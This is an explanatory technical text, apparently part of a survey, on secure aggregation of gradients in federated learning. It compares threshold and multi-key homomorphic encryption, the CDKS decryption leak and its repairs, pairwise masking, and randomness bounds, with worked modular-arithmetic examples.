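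They also proved that BFV, BGV and CKKS in their basic forms cannot satisfy the general definition if users can add ciphertexts without immediately refreshing the noise. No choice of parameters can therefore make the basic schemes safe for every calculation, which strengthens the case for restricting which calculations are allowed.

### Is CKKS or BFV better with large noise?

Checri and colleagues argued in 2024 that large smudging noise makes CKKS unattractive for threshold encryption, because the noise stays in the result and could overwhelm the message. They expected results on 64-bit data to be useless.

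Morona-Mínguez and colleagues reached a different conclusion for federated averaging. CKKS can use a larger scale factor to keep the noise below the digits that participants need. This requires a larger modulus, but BFV also needs a larger modulus to round correctly. They compared the two schemes at λ = 128, with the same precision for the final result:

| Participants | Precision | Smallest modulus, BFV | Smallest modulus, CKKS | Computing time per round, BFV | Computing time per round, CKKS |
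|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45 bits | 232 bits | 238 bits | 3.9 s | 3.9 s |
| 32 | 60 bits | 280 bits | 259 bits | 8.7 s | 8.0 s |

The schemes performed about equally well at ordinary precision, and CKKS did better at very high precision. Most of that advantage came from a rounding error in BFV's original decryption formula, and a small change to the formula would largely remove it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that CKKS can match or exceed BFV for this task.

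They also see a possible benefit in the noise that CKKS leaves behind, because it makes the aggregate slightly less exact, which could make training data harder to infer. BFV offers no such protection unless participants add noise to their gradients themselves, which uses up some of the available precision.

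## How do independent key pairs work, and why did an early design leak?

In multi-key encryption, each participant creates its own key pair independently, and the server can still add up their ciphertexts. The best-known practical design leaks if a federation uses it only to add gradients. The server can use each participant's contribution to the joint decryption to decrypt that participant's own ciphertext, so it can read every gradient without any participant's collusion. Researchers have proposed two repairs. One encrypts under the sum of all public keys, which makes the system a form of threshold encryption. The other keeps the keys independent and hides the contributions behind encrypted masks.

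### Adding ciphertexts made with different keys

Participants in a threshold system must build a collective public key before anyone can encrypt. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, see this as the main drawback of threshold systems because it fixes the list of participants during setup. (This is a different Wu from the one who analysed ShieldFL.) In a multi-key system, participants agree only on public parameters, including a random polynomial a. Each participant i then draws a secret s_i and publishes b_i = −a·s_i + e_i. This has the same form as a participant's contribution in the threshold scheme, but nobody adds these values together. A hospital can therefore join later by publishing its own key, without the others changing theirs.

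The server cannot add these ciphertexts in the usual way, because decryption multiplies the second half of a ciphertext by the secret key, and each participant has a different key. If A's second half is 123 and B's is 456, neither A's key nor B's key can decrypt a ciphertext whose second half is their sum, 579.

The server therefore converts the ciphertexts to a common format that has one shared first component and a separate component for each participant. It puts a participant's second half in that participant's own place and fills the other places with zeros. In the miniature scheme, suppose A, B and C have the independent secret keys 2, 4 and 1 and encrypt the gradients 3, 5 and 8 with the same random numbers and errors as before:

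| Participant | Secret key | Gradient | First component | A's place | B's place | C's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 785 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 225 | 0 | 456 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 292 | 0 | 0 | 789 |
| Total, modulo 1000 | | 16 | 302 | 123 | 456 | 789 |

B's first component, for example, is −4·456 − 1 + 50 = −1775, or 225 modulo 1000. Someone who held all three keys could decrypt the total by computing

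302 + 123·2 + 456·4 + 789·1 = 3161,

which is 161 modulo 1000 and decodes to 16. Decryption needs the key of every participant whose ciphertext is in the total. The total also gets longer as the federation grows, since it has one component more than there are participants, while an ordinary ciphertext always has two.

López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan proposed the first multi-key scheme in 2012. Several later schemes encrypted only one bit at a time, and their ciphertexts grew with the square of the number of participants. Wu and colleagues calculated that one training step for a small neural network would require 33 GB of traffic with such a scheme, compared with 7 MB with a modern one.

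The modern design dates from 2019, when Chen, Dai and colleagues published multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*. To their knowledge, this was the first practical implementation of a multi-key scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. Multiplying two ciphertexts that involved four parties took 116 milliseconds with BFV and 67 with CKKS. The design is known as CDKS, a name Wu and colleagues also use for a faster version from 2023.

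### How the server reads each gradient

Nobody should hold all the secret keys, so CDKS divides the decryption among the participants. Each participant multiplies the component in its own place by its secret key, adds some noise and returns the result as its partial decryption. B computes 456·4 = 1824, or 824 modulo 1000, and with noise of 1 it sends 825. If A sends 245 and C sends 790, the server obtains

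302 + 245 + 825 + 790 = 2162,

which is 162 modulo 1000 and decodes to 16. The total is correct.

But the server also has the ciphertext that B sent at the start of the round, whose first half is 225. Adding B's partial decryption gives 225 + 825 = 1050, or 50 modulo 1000, which decodes to B's gradient, 5. The same addition gives 785 + 245 = 1030 for A, which decodes to 3, and 292 + 790 = 1082 for C, which decodes to 8.

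In general, if c0,i is the first half of participant i's ciphertext and ν_i its partial decryption, then

c0,i + ν_i ≈ the gradient of participant i.

The leak arises because the other participants contribute only zeros in B's place, so the number that B multiplies by its key is still 456, as B sent it. B could have computed its partial decryption before the server added anything, so the partial decryption cannot depend on the total.

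The same property is useful if a participant drops out. The server can leave A out of the total and still use the partial decryptions from B and C: 225 + 292 + 825 + 790 = 2132, or 132 modulo 1000, which decodes to 13. But the server can also leave out everyone except B, so that the total contains only B's value.

This leak occurs even if everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. CDKS used in this way therefore protects gradients from a curious server less well than a shared key does, because the server can exploit a shared key only with a participant's help. If participants broadcast their partial decryptions, anyone else who has B's original ciphertext can also read B's gradient.

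More noise would not solve the problem, because any noise B adds to its partial decryption also ends up in the total. Noise large enough to hide B's gradient would distort that total.

Ma and colleagues described the leak in 2021 and concluded that the CKKS version of CDKS was "not directly applicable to federated learning". They considered having the participants add up their partial decryptions and send the server only the sum, 1860 in the example, which the server could not use to decrypt any single ciphertext. They rejected this because a participant who handled the others' partial decryptions could pass them to the server. A protocol that added them up without revealing them to anyone would avoid this, but the participants could use the same protocol to add up their gradients directly.

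### Is the scheme at fault, or the way people use it?

Wu and colleagues analysed the leak in detail in 2025. They call it "a fundamental flaw in CDKS" and write that the scheme does not provide the security claimed for it, but the original paper supports a narrower conclusion.

Chen and colleagues claim only that their schemes are secure in the chosen-plaintext game, where the attacker never sees a partial decryption. This claim still holds, because their encryption works as in ordinary BFV and CKKS. Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the attacker sees all the ciphertexts and partial decryptions but must learn nothing beyond the final result. CDKS does not meet this definition when it is used only for addition.

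Chen and colleagues also had a different application in mind. In their main example, one party encrypts an image, another encrypts a neural network, and a cloud server classifies the image without seeing either. This requires multiplying the ciphertexts, which mixes their components. The component a party later helps decrypt therefore differs from the one it sent, so the simple addition that exposes B's gradient does not work.

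They presented their joint decryption as "one simple solution" and allowed for any other secure method that did the same job. But they described it for both schemes without excluding sums of fresh ciphertexts, even though addition is one of the schemes' basic operations. A developer who followed the paper step by step to add gradients would have built a system that leaks. The encryption is sound, but the published decryption procedure is unsafe for addition, and they should have said so. Ma and colleagues similarly wrote that joint decryption needs an additional secure method.

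Wu and colleagues say two systems inherit the leak. One is a federated learning architecture that Hao, Lin and others published in 2024 to withstand several kinds of attack at once. The other, by Nawaz and others, trains Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, on distributed data. Wu and colleagues do not examine how either system decrypts its results, so their claim holds only if both use the CDKS procedure unchanged.

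### Encrypting under the sum of all public keys

Ma and colleagues repaired the leak with a scheme called xMK-CKKS. The participants create their key pairs as before, but encrypt under the sum of all N public keys, which is the collective public key of threshold encryption:

b̃ = b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N.

To encrypt the message m_i, participant i draws a small random polynomial v_i and small errors and computes

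(c0,i, c1,i) = (v_i·b̃ + m_i + error, v_i·a + error).

The rest of the round follows the threshold scheme in which every participant must help decrypt. The server adds the ciphertexts position by position to get a total (C0, C1), and each participant returns D_i = s_i·C1 + noise. The sum C0 + D_1 + … + D_N is approximately the sum of the messages.

Each participant now applies its key to the second half of the encrypted total instead of to its own ciphertext. In the earlier example with a collective public key, B's ciphertext was (857, 456) and the encrypted total was (585, 368). B's partial decryption was 472 before noise. If the server adds 472 to the first half of B's ciphertext, it gets 857 + 472 = 1329, which reduces to 329 and decodes to 33 instead of 5.

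Ma and colleagues call their scheme, xMK-CKKS, multi-key because each participant has its own key pair, but participants no longer encrypt under their individual public keys. The label is as imprecise here as it is for the system of Kasyap and colleagues. Wu and colleagues use xMK-CKKS as the threshold scheme in their experiments.

The repair loses the main advantage of independent keys, because whenever someone joins or leaves, the sum of the public keys changes and everyone has to encrypt under the new sum. As published, xMK-CKKS also needs every participant in every round, so a single absence prevents decryption.

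### Does the first repair withstand collusion?

Ma and colleagues state that the server can collude with fewer than N − 1 of the N participants without learning anything about another participant's update. In a federation of ten, that means up to eight colluders, the most any system can tolerate.

They support this by examining two attacks. In the first, everyone except B applies their keys to B's ciphertext. In the example, A and C hold the keys 2 and 1, so they compute 857 + 456·3 = 2225, or 225 modulo 1000. This is the same first half that B would have sent under its own key in CDKS. The colluders have removed their own parts of the combined key, but the result is still encrypted under B's. In the second attack, the colluders subtract their own updates from the total, which leaves the sum of at least two honest participants' updates.

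Both arguments are correct, but they do not cover attacks that use small differences in decrypted results to recover keys. The amount of noise in the partial decryptions matters for these attacks, and it differs between the two versions of Ma and colleagues' paper. In the 2021 preprint, participants drew this noise from a wider distribution than that of the ordinary encryption errors. In the 2022 journal version, they drew it from the same distribution as the errors, with a standard deviation of 3.2. As described in the previous section, Checri and colleagues recovered the key of a threshold BFV system that used this amount of noise.

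xMK-CKKS decrypts in the same way as threshold schemes, so it should also need the much larger smudging noise that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues require for those schemes. Its ciphertexts would then be larger than those in the published experiments.

Ma and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they leave protection against poisoning to future work.

### How xMK-CKKS performed

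Ma and colleagues tested the scheme on ten Jetson Nanos, small computers that represented health sensors. The devices trained a model to recognise falls from accelerometer recordings of 17 healthy young volunteers. With 20 passes over the local data per round, the model's accuracy was 94.28% with encryption and 94.47% without. With one pass, it was 90.15% with encryption and 90.54% without. The devices drew an average of 2.4 watts during training with encryption and 2.3 watts without.

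The repair added little computing time. In tests with up to a third of a million weights, the scheme took about as long as the leaking CKKS version of CDKS and much less time than Paillier.

The communication figures are less clear. The journal version gives 24 KB for an encrypted update, compared with 378 KB for Paillier, plus two messages of 43 KB each for joint decryption. But each of those messages has the format of half a ciphertext, so it should not be larger than a whole one. The preprint gave 296 KB for Paillier and 87 KB for the encrypted update, which is consistent with 43 KB for each half. xMK-CKKS sent less data than Paillier in both versions, but the fall detection model had only 492 weights, so this comparison is weak evidence about large networks.

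Walskaar and Tran (2023), in *Lattice-Based Cryptography for Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, a master's thesis, built xMK-CKKS into Flower, a widely used framework for federated learning. They trained a network with about 949,000 parameters to detect COVID-19 in lung scans:

| Participants | Time without encryption | Time with xMK-CKKS | Accuracy without encryption | Accuracy with xMK-CKKS |
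|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 s | 237 s | 93% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 185 s | 248 s | 92% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 191 s | 317 s | 93% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 225 s | 417 s | 50% | 50% |

The overhead rose from 29% with two participants to 85% with ten. All the participants ran on one machine, so competition for its processor may explain part of the increase. With ten participants, the model did no better than guessing even without encryption, so encryption did not cause the poor performance.

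Walskaar and Tran describe their work as mostly a proof of concept and chose some of the security parameters arbitrarily. They also reduced each secret key to a polynomial with one coefficient, whereas Ma and colleagues used 65,536 coefficients. Walskaar and Tran's experiment shows that developers can fit the scheme into an existing framework, but its timings do not apply to a secure deployment.

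### Masks that cancel during decryption

Wu and colleagues designed SMHE (Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption) to close the leak while keeping independent keys. Before asking for partial decryptions, the server adds encrypted random values, called masks, to the component in each participant's position. The masks cancel when all the partial decryptions are combined.

Suppose B draws a small random value r. Besides its encrypted gradient, B sends the server two additional items:

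- cz, an encryption of zero under B's public key that uses r as its randomness
- Γ, an encryption of r itself

The server combines Γ with the public keys of A and B to produce a third ciphertext, cx. Write ⟨sk, c⟩ for the result of decrypting a ciphertext c with the key sk, where sk is B's key and sk′ is A's. SMHE depends on the equation

⟨sk, cx⟩ + ⟨sk′, cz⟩ ≈ 0.

Decrypting cz with B's key would give roughly zero, but decrypting it with A's key gives a random-looking value, approximately r·(b_B − b_A). The server knows both public keys but not r, so it multiplies the encrypted r by b_A − b_B. The resulting ciphertext, cx, encrypts the opposite value under B's key, so the two values cancel.

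In the miniature scheme, let a = 321 and leave out the noise. The public keys are then −321·2 = −642, or 358, for A and −321·4 = −1284, or 716, for B. If r = 3, the first two steps are:

1. B computes cz = (3·716, 3·321), which is (148, 963) modulo 1000. A's key would turn this into 148 + 963·2 = 2074, or 74.
2. The server needs a ciphertext that B's key turns into −74, or 926. One possibility is cx = (126, 200), because 126 + 200·4 = 926.

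Suppose only A and B take part. The server adds up their ciphertexts, then adds the first halves of cz and cx to the common first component. It adds the second half of cz in A's place and the second half of cx in B's place:

| | First component | A's place | B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two ciphertexts | 10 | 123 | 456 |
| cz | 148 | 963 | 0 |
| cx | 126 | 0 | 200 |
| Masked total, modulo 1000 | 284 | 86 | 656 |

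A returns 86·2 = 172, and B returns 656·4 = 2624, which is 624 modulo 1000. The server computes 284 + 172 + 624 = 1080, or 80, which decodes to 8, the sum of 3 and 5. If it instead adds B's partial decryption to the first half of B's original ciphertext, it gets 225 + 624 = 849, which decodes to 85, so B's gradient of 5 no longer appears. In the full scheme, the server adds a mask from A in the same way.

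### Why B encrypts its random value in pieces

Every ciphertext contains noise, and multiplying a ciphertext by a large number multiplies the noise too. In the example, the server has to multiply the encryption of r by 358 − 716 = −358, or 642 modulo 1000. This would make the noise 642 times as large and the result unreadable.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with a standard technique called gadget decomposition, which works like writing a number in digits. B encrypts r, 10r and 100r separately. The server multiplies these ciphertexts by 2, 4 and 6 and adds the results, which gives

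2·r + 4·10r + 6·100r = 642r.

If the three ciphertexts have equally large noise, the noise in the result is at most 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 times as large. The experiments used eight pieces instead of three. This technique makes masks practical for BFV and CKKS. Earlier multi-key schemes used masks only in designs that encrypt one bit at a time.

### What do the masks cost?

Wu and colleagues report that SMHE increases running time and traffic to less than twice those of CDKS. Their measurements mostly support this, but not for the smaller of their two networks, which recognises handwritten digits and has 109,386 parameters. The larger one, a reduced version of the image classifier AlexNet, has about 1.25 million.

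| Measurement | Network | CDKS | SMHE | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per training step | Small | 7 MB | 16 MB | 2.3 |
| Traffic per training step | AlexNet | 76.5 MB | 139.5 MB | 1.8 |
| Server time per step | Small | 0.97 s | 2.17 s | 2.2 |
| Server time per step | AlexNet | 31.23 s | 38.22 s | 1.2 |
| Participant's time per step | AlexNet | 2.72 s | 4.64 s | 1.7 |
| Complete training | Small | 3.57 h | 6.22 h | 1.7 |
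| Complete training | AlexNet | 180.12 h | 232.49 h | 1.3 |

The full training times are estimates for ten participants, based on a simulation on one computer. Without encryption, Wu and colleagues estimated 0.13 hours for the small network and 4.21 hours for AlexNet. Encryption therefore adds far more time than the masks do. The models trained with SMHE were about as accurate as the unencrypted ones, at 97.90% versus 97.94% for the small network and 73.84% versus 74.01% for AlexNet.

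xMK-CKKS needed exactly as much traffic as CDKS, so it is the cheaper repair by this measure. SMHE was faster at creating keys, which took 0.08 seconds for the small network instead of 5.09 seconds, because each participant works alone. This matters most in federations whose membership changes often, since a stable group creates its keys only once.

Wu and colleagues also tested both systems with the server excluding some participants. When it excluded half of the 50 participants, SMHE still reached an accuracy of over 85% on the small network and 66% on AlexNet. The threshold system failed once too few participants remained to decrypt. Wu and colleagues had set its threshold at 80% of the participants, although xMK-CKKS as published requires all of them.

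This flexibility applies only to participants excluded before the server adds up the ciphertexts and masks. If a participant drops out afterwards, the others cannot decrypt that total without the missing participant's key.

### What the security proof for SMHE covers

Wu and colleagues prove SMHE secure against a semi-honest attacker who sees all the ciphertexts, public keys, partial decryptions and the final result. A curious server working alone is in this position, and in CDKS such a server could read every gradient. They leave malicious parties to future work and suggest that participants could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed the protocol.

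The proof assumes all participants are honest, so the attacker never holds any of their secret keys. It therefore does not show what a server could learn by colluding with one or more participants. Independent keys prevent a colluder from decrypting another participant's ciphertext directly, but SMHE also relies on the masks to hide the partial decryptions. A proof of security against collusion would have to show that the masks still hide them when the attacker knows some of the secret keys.

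The proof also assumes that the noise in the partial decryptions makes them look random, without calculating how much noise this requires. In the experiments, each coefficient of this noise was either 0 or 1, which is even less noise than in xMK-CKKS.

For a federation mainly concerned about collusion, xMK-CKKS currently has the stronger theoretical support if participants add enough smudging noise. The guarantee for threshold encryption then also applies to it.

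## Can participants protect gradients without any common public key?

Participants can protect gradients without a common public key in two ways. Both can protect individual gradients from a server that colludes with all but two participants. In the first, each pair of participants agrees on a random number that one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the results. In the second, each participant encrypts under its own secret key, and a common random value makes the ciphertexts compatible. This avoids the very large smudging noise that threshold encryption needs.

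### Masks that cancel in pairs

The best-known system of the first kind comes from Google, whose researchers wanted to train models on phones. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Suppose A and B agree on the number 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11. These numbers are the pairwise masks. In each pair, the first participant adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

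| Participant | Gradient | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | +20 | +7 | 30 |
| B | 5 | −20 | – | +11 | −4 |
| C | 8 | −7 | −11 | – | −10 |

The server adds 30, −4 and −10 and gets 16, the sum of the gradients. It doesn't decrypt anything, so there is no decryption key to leak. In the real protocol, participants calculate modulo a fixed number and draw each mask at random from the whole range. The masked gradients then look like random numbers with the right total.

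If A colludes with the server, they can remove the masks 20 and 7. B's number becomes −4 + 20 = 16, and C's becomes −10 + 7 = −3. Both still contain the mask 11, which only B and C know. B's gradient could equally be 5 with a mask of 11 or 7 with a mask of 9. The colluders learn only that B and C contributed 16 − 3 = 13 between them, which A could have worked out from the total. In a larger federation, every pair of honest participants shares a mask that the colluders don't know.

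A mask must be as long as the gradient, which may have millions of entries, so participants agree on a short random number, called a seed, and expand it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties calculate the same secret from messages that anyone may read.

For example, suppose participants use powers of 5 modulo 23. A chooses the secret 4 and publishes 5⁴ = 625, which is 4 modulo 23. B chooses the secret 3 and publishes 5³ = 125, which is 10 modulo 23. A raises B's published number to the power of 4, B raises A's published number to the power of 3, and both get 18 modulo 23. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows an efficient way to find this result from the published values on a conventional computer, though a large quantum computer could do it.

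Each participant publishes one such value and derives a different seed with every other participant. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that, for gradients with 16-bit entries, this protection multiplies the data a participant transfers by 1.73 with 1,024 participants and about a million entries, and by 1.98 with 16,384 participants and 16.8 million entries.

### Why does each participant need a second mask?

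If C loses its connection after agreeing on its masks, nothing cancels them, and the server adds 30 and −4 to get 26 instead of 8. To allow for this, each participant uses Shamir secret sharing to split its Diffie–Hellman secret and gives the others one share each. Any t participants can then help the server reconstruct C's masks, 7 and 11, and subtract them from the total.

This creates a new leak if C was merely slow. Suppose the server has already reconstructed the masks when C's message, −10, arrives. The server can then calculate C's gradient, −10 + 7 + 11 = 8, without breaking the protocol or colluding with any participant.

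Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second, personal mask. C expands another random seed into a mask of, say, 50, adds it to its message and also gives the others shares of this seed. C now sends 40. The server must decide whether C counts as absent or present:

- If C is absent, the others reveal their shares of its Diffie–Hellman secret. A late message would give the server only 40 + 7 + 11 = 58, because the personal mask still hides the gradient.
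- If C is present, the others reveal their shares of its personal seed. The server can subtract 50, but the pairwise masks still hide the gradient until it adds up all the messages.

An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for the same person. If A, B and C have the personal masks 100, 200 and 50, the server receives 130, 196 and 40. It adds these values to get 366, then subtracts the personal masks to get 16.

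Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a semi-honest server colluding with fewer than t participants learns nothing about the others' gradients beyond their sum. If the server colluded with t participants, it would have enough shares to reconstruct everyone's masks, so the threshold limits how many colluders the complete protocol tolerates, as in threshold encryption.

A malicious server could tell some participants that C is present and others that C is absent, and so collect both kinds of share. An earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), prevents this by raising the threshold. The threshold must exceed half of the participants if the server follows the protocol. It must rise to two thirds if the server may lie about who is absent, and to four fifths if the server can also read some participants' memory.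 The 2017 version adds a round in which participants sign the list of those still present, so that they can detect conflicting lists.

Some later protocols reduce the overhead by having each participant agree on masks with only some of the others. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) gives SecAgg+ as an example. The choice of partners affects protection against collusion, because if everyone who shares a pairwise mask with B colludes with the server, they can remove all of B's pairwise masks.

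### How much randomness does protection from collusion require?

Seeds and pseudorandom generators protect gradients only against attackers with limited computing power. Information theorists study attackers with unlimited computing power, against whom participants need truly random numbers rather than numbers generated from a short seed.

Let K be the number of participants and T the number of colluders. Zhao and Sun proved the basic result for federations with a server. For each gradient entry, every participant must hold at least one random number and send at least one number. All participants together need at least

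K − 1

independent random numbers. The server receives K masked numbers and may learn only their total, which leaves K − 1 independent pieces of information to hide. Perfect secrecy requires at least one random number for each of them.

In *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the same minimum for federations without a server, in which participants broadcast their masked gradients and each calculates the total. Their result holds if a curious participant colludes with up to K − 3 others, leaving at least two honest participants.

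The scheme that reaches the minimum gives K − 1 participants independent random numbers as masks and gives the last participant the negative of their sum. In the example above, A's pairwise masks add up to 27, B's to −9 and C's to −18. These three totals add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. A, B and C could therefore have used the totals directly as masks, which takes two independent random numbers instead of three. If A colludes with the server, they know that the other two masks add up to −27, but not what each of them is.

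The minimum does not depend on T, so protecting against more colluders takes no extra randomness in this scheme. However, someone has to create and distribute masks that add up to zero, and Zhang and colleagues assume a trusted third party does this. A server that colluded with this party could remove every mask, so the scheme brings back the single point of failure that per-participant keys are meant to eliminate.

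Pairwise masks avoid the third party but require more randomness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine this difference in *The Capacity of Collusion-Resilient Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys*, where every group of G participants shares an independent key. They cite Zhao and Sun's result that, in a federation with a server, each group key needs at least

(K − T − 1) / C(K − T, G)

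random numbers per gradient entry, where C(K − T, G) is the number of groups of size G among the honest participants. The colluders know every key that any of them holds. Only keys shared entirely among honest participants still protect anything, and these must supply K − T − 1 random numbers.

For pairs, G = 2 and the formula simplifies to 2/(K − T). With ten participants and no colluders besides the server, each pair needs only one random number for every five entries. With eight colluders, only one honest pair remains, and its key alone must protect every entry. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues gives every pair a full-length mask, which is the minimum needed to protect against K − 2 colluders. Li and colleagues prove that without a server, the minimum for each group key is (K − T − 2) / C(K − T − 1, G), because the curious participant takes the server's place.

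If participants may drop out, the amount of randomness needed also depends on the number of colluders. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, give a scheme that uses K(T + 1) random numbers per entry. Each of the K participants generates one number as its mask and T more to split the mask into shares that reveal nothing to T colluders. Zhu, Wan and Caire prove that no scheme can use fewer random numbers if K is at least 2T + 1, and that otherwise the minimum is more than half of K(T + 1).

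The table gives the minimum total for ten participants and a server:

| Colluding participants | Fixed group, any kind of key | Fixed group, one key per pair | Participants may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| 8 | 9 | 45 | 90 |

Federations can use fewer random numbers if some gradients aren't sensitive. In *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (Li, Zhang and Caire, 2025), participants specify whose gradients need protection and which groups might collude. The minimum number of random numbers for K participants never exceeds K − 1 and is sometimes lower. In one example with five participants, only the first two need protection, and the largest group that a curious participant might collude with is participants 2 and 5. Three random numbers are enough in this case, instead of four.

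Participants 3 and 4 still need masks in this example, even though their own gradients are not secret. If participant 4 colludes with 2 and 5, the three of them know every gradient except those of 1 and 3. If participant 3's gradient were unmasked, they could find participant 1's by subtraction.

*Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion* (2026) extends the analysis to U servers with V participants each. With (U − 1)(V − 1) or more colluders, the participants need at least UV − 1 random numbers, again one fewer than the number of participants.

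These minimums apply to perfect secrecy, so they don't determine how much data a practical system must exchange. A truly random mask for a million 16-bit entries would take at least 2 MB per pair. Bonawitz and colleagues replace it with 256-bit key-agreement messages, which makes security depend on an unproven hardness assumption.

### Adding ciphertexts under different secret keys

The second design uses encryption instead of plain masks. In CDKS, the multi-key scheme from the previous section, the server cannot simply add two ciphertexts because each participant chooses its own random second half. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues (2026) remove this obstacle by having everyone use the same random value a. In the miniature scheme, participant i encrypts the gradient m_i under its own secret key s_i as

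b_i = −a·s_i + e_i + 10m_i.

If the server adds these values for all participants, it gets

−a·(s_1 + … + s_L) + (e_1 + … + e_L) + 10(m_1 + … + m_L).

This is an encryption of the total under the sum of the secret keys, although the participants have not published any keys or agreed on a collective one. The value a need not be secret, so participants can generate it from a common seed and a counter and send only b_i, which halves the size of the ciphertext.

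Without a further safeguard, this scheme would leak as CDKS does, because B's contribution to the joint decryption, a·s_B, would cancel the −a·s_B in its ciphertext.

The participants prevent this by creating random shares r_i that add up to zero. Each participant chooses one number for every other participant and keeps a number that brings its own row to zero. It sends the others their numbers over private, authenticated channels, and everyone adds up what they have received and kept. Modulo 1000, this could look as follows:

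| Chosen by | For A | For B | For C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 450 | 150 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 700 | 100 | 0 |
| Share | 100 | 350 | 550 | 0 |

Participants encrypt with s_i + r_i but use only s_i for the partial decryption. Let a = 321 and let the secret keys be 2, 4 and 1, as before. All results are modulo 1000:

| Participant | s + r | Gradient m | Noise e | Ciphertext −321(s + r) + e + 10m | New noise | Partial decryption 321s − e + new noise |
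|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 3 | 1 | 289 | −1 | 640 |
| B | 354 | 5 | −1 | 415 | 1 | 286 |
| C | 551 | 8 | 1 | 210 | −1 | 319 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 1 | 914 | −1 | 245 |

The shares cancel in the total, so the server gets 914 + 245 = 1159, which is 159 modulo 1000. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 16. If the server instead adds B's partial decryption to B's ciphertext, it gets 415 + 286 = 701, which decodes to 70. Without the share, B's ciphertext would have been 765, and the same addition would have given 1051, or 51 modulo 1000, which decodes to B's gradient of 5.

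The shares serve the same purpose as the masks in the first design. Multiplied by −321, they become 900, 650 and 450, which sum to zero modulo 1000. Participants create the shares only once, and each new value of a turns them into new masks. Participants must never use the same a twice with the same keys, because the server could then cancel the repeated mask by subtraction, as in the proposed attack on MicroSecAgg.

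### How participants cancel their own noise

Threshold encryption needs large smudging noise to hide the noise in the ciphertexts. Participants cannot subtract the ciphertext noise instead, because part of it comes from the collective public key and nobody knows that part.

A participant that encrypts with its own secret key chooses all the noise in its ciphertext, and therefore knows it. In the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each participant records this noise, e_i, when it encrypts, then subtracts it from its partial decryption and adds fresh noise of ordinary size. In the example, the ciphertexts contained a combined noise of 1, but the decrypted value of 159 contains only the new noise, −1. The new noise is independent of the ciphertexts, so learning it gives no equation for the keys.

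Participants have to store the recorded noise, but they can delete it at the end of the round. Tracking the noise would be harder if a federation did arbitrary calculations on ciphertexts, but it only adds them. An earlier scheme by Pedrouzo-Ulloa and others (2023) also used shares that add up to zero, but it did not cancel the noise, so its ciphertexts needed extra space to compensate.

A participant can calculate its partial decryption before the server adds anything, because the calculation needs only a, the secret key and the two noise values. The same property exposed the gradients in CDKS, but here the shares protect them. The property also defeats a trick that works against threshold encryption, in which the server presents B's ciphertext as the total. In the example, the server would add all the partial decryptions to B's ciphertext and get 415 + 245 = 660, which decodes to 66 instead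 of 5.

### What does the security theorem guarantee?

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove that their protocol protects the honest participants' gradients from a semi-honest attacker who controls the server and up to L − 1 of the L participants. The proof assumes that ring learning with errors is hard, that the attacker chooses the colluders in advance, and that the setup creates the shares securely.

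The proof constructs a simulator, an algorithm that is given only the colluders' inputs and the total, and imitates every message the colluders would see. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these imitations from the real messages, so the messages give the colluders no usable information beyond what they could infer from the total and their own gradients.

This result is stronger than the proof for SMHE, the repaired version of CDKS, because that proof assumes all participants are honest. The stronger result covers the BFV and CKKS versions of the protocol. It does not cover a malicious server, so the failure of the trick above is encouraging but doesn't prove security against one.

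The protocol also lets a federation decide whether the server learns the total, because any participant can collect the partial decryptions and combine them with the encrypted total. With the pairwise masks of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server always obtains the total.

### Size and speed compared with threshold encryption

The new ciphertexts are smaller because participants send one component instead of two and because each component has to accommodate less noise. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two sizes as

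2 · (log₂ B_threshold + log₂ C) / (log₂ B_new + log₂ C),

where each B is an upper limit on the noise in the decrypted result and C grows with the required precision. The noise limit for the new protocol is simply the number of participants times the limit for one noise value. For threshold encryption, it also contains the factor of about 2⁶⁴ for smudging and a factor for the noise in the collective public key. For 5 to 100 participants, the estimates are:

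| log₂ C, roughly the precision in bits | How many times larger threshold ciphertexts are |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13–16 |
| 10 | 10–12 |
| 20 | About 8 |
| 32–64 | 4.3–6.3 |
| 128 | About 3.3 |

At very high precision, the gradient itself takes up most of the space, and the ratio approaches 2.

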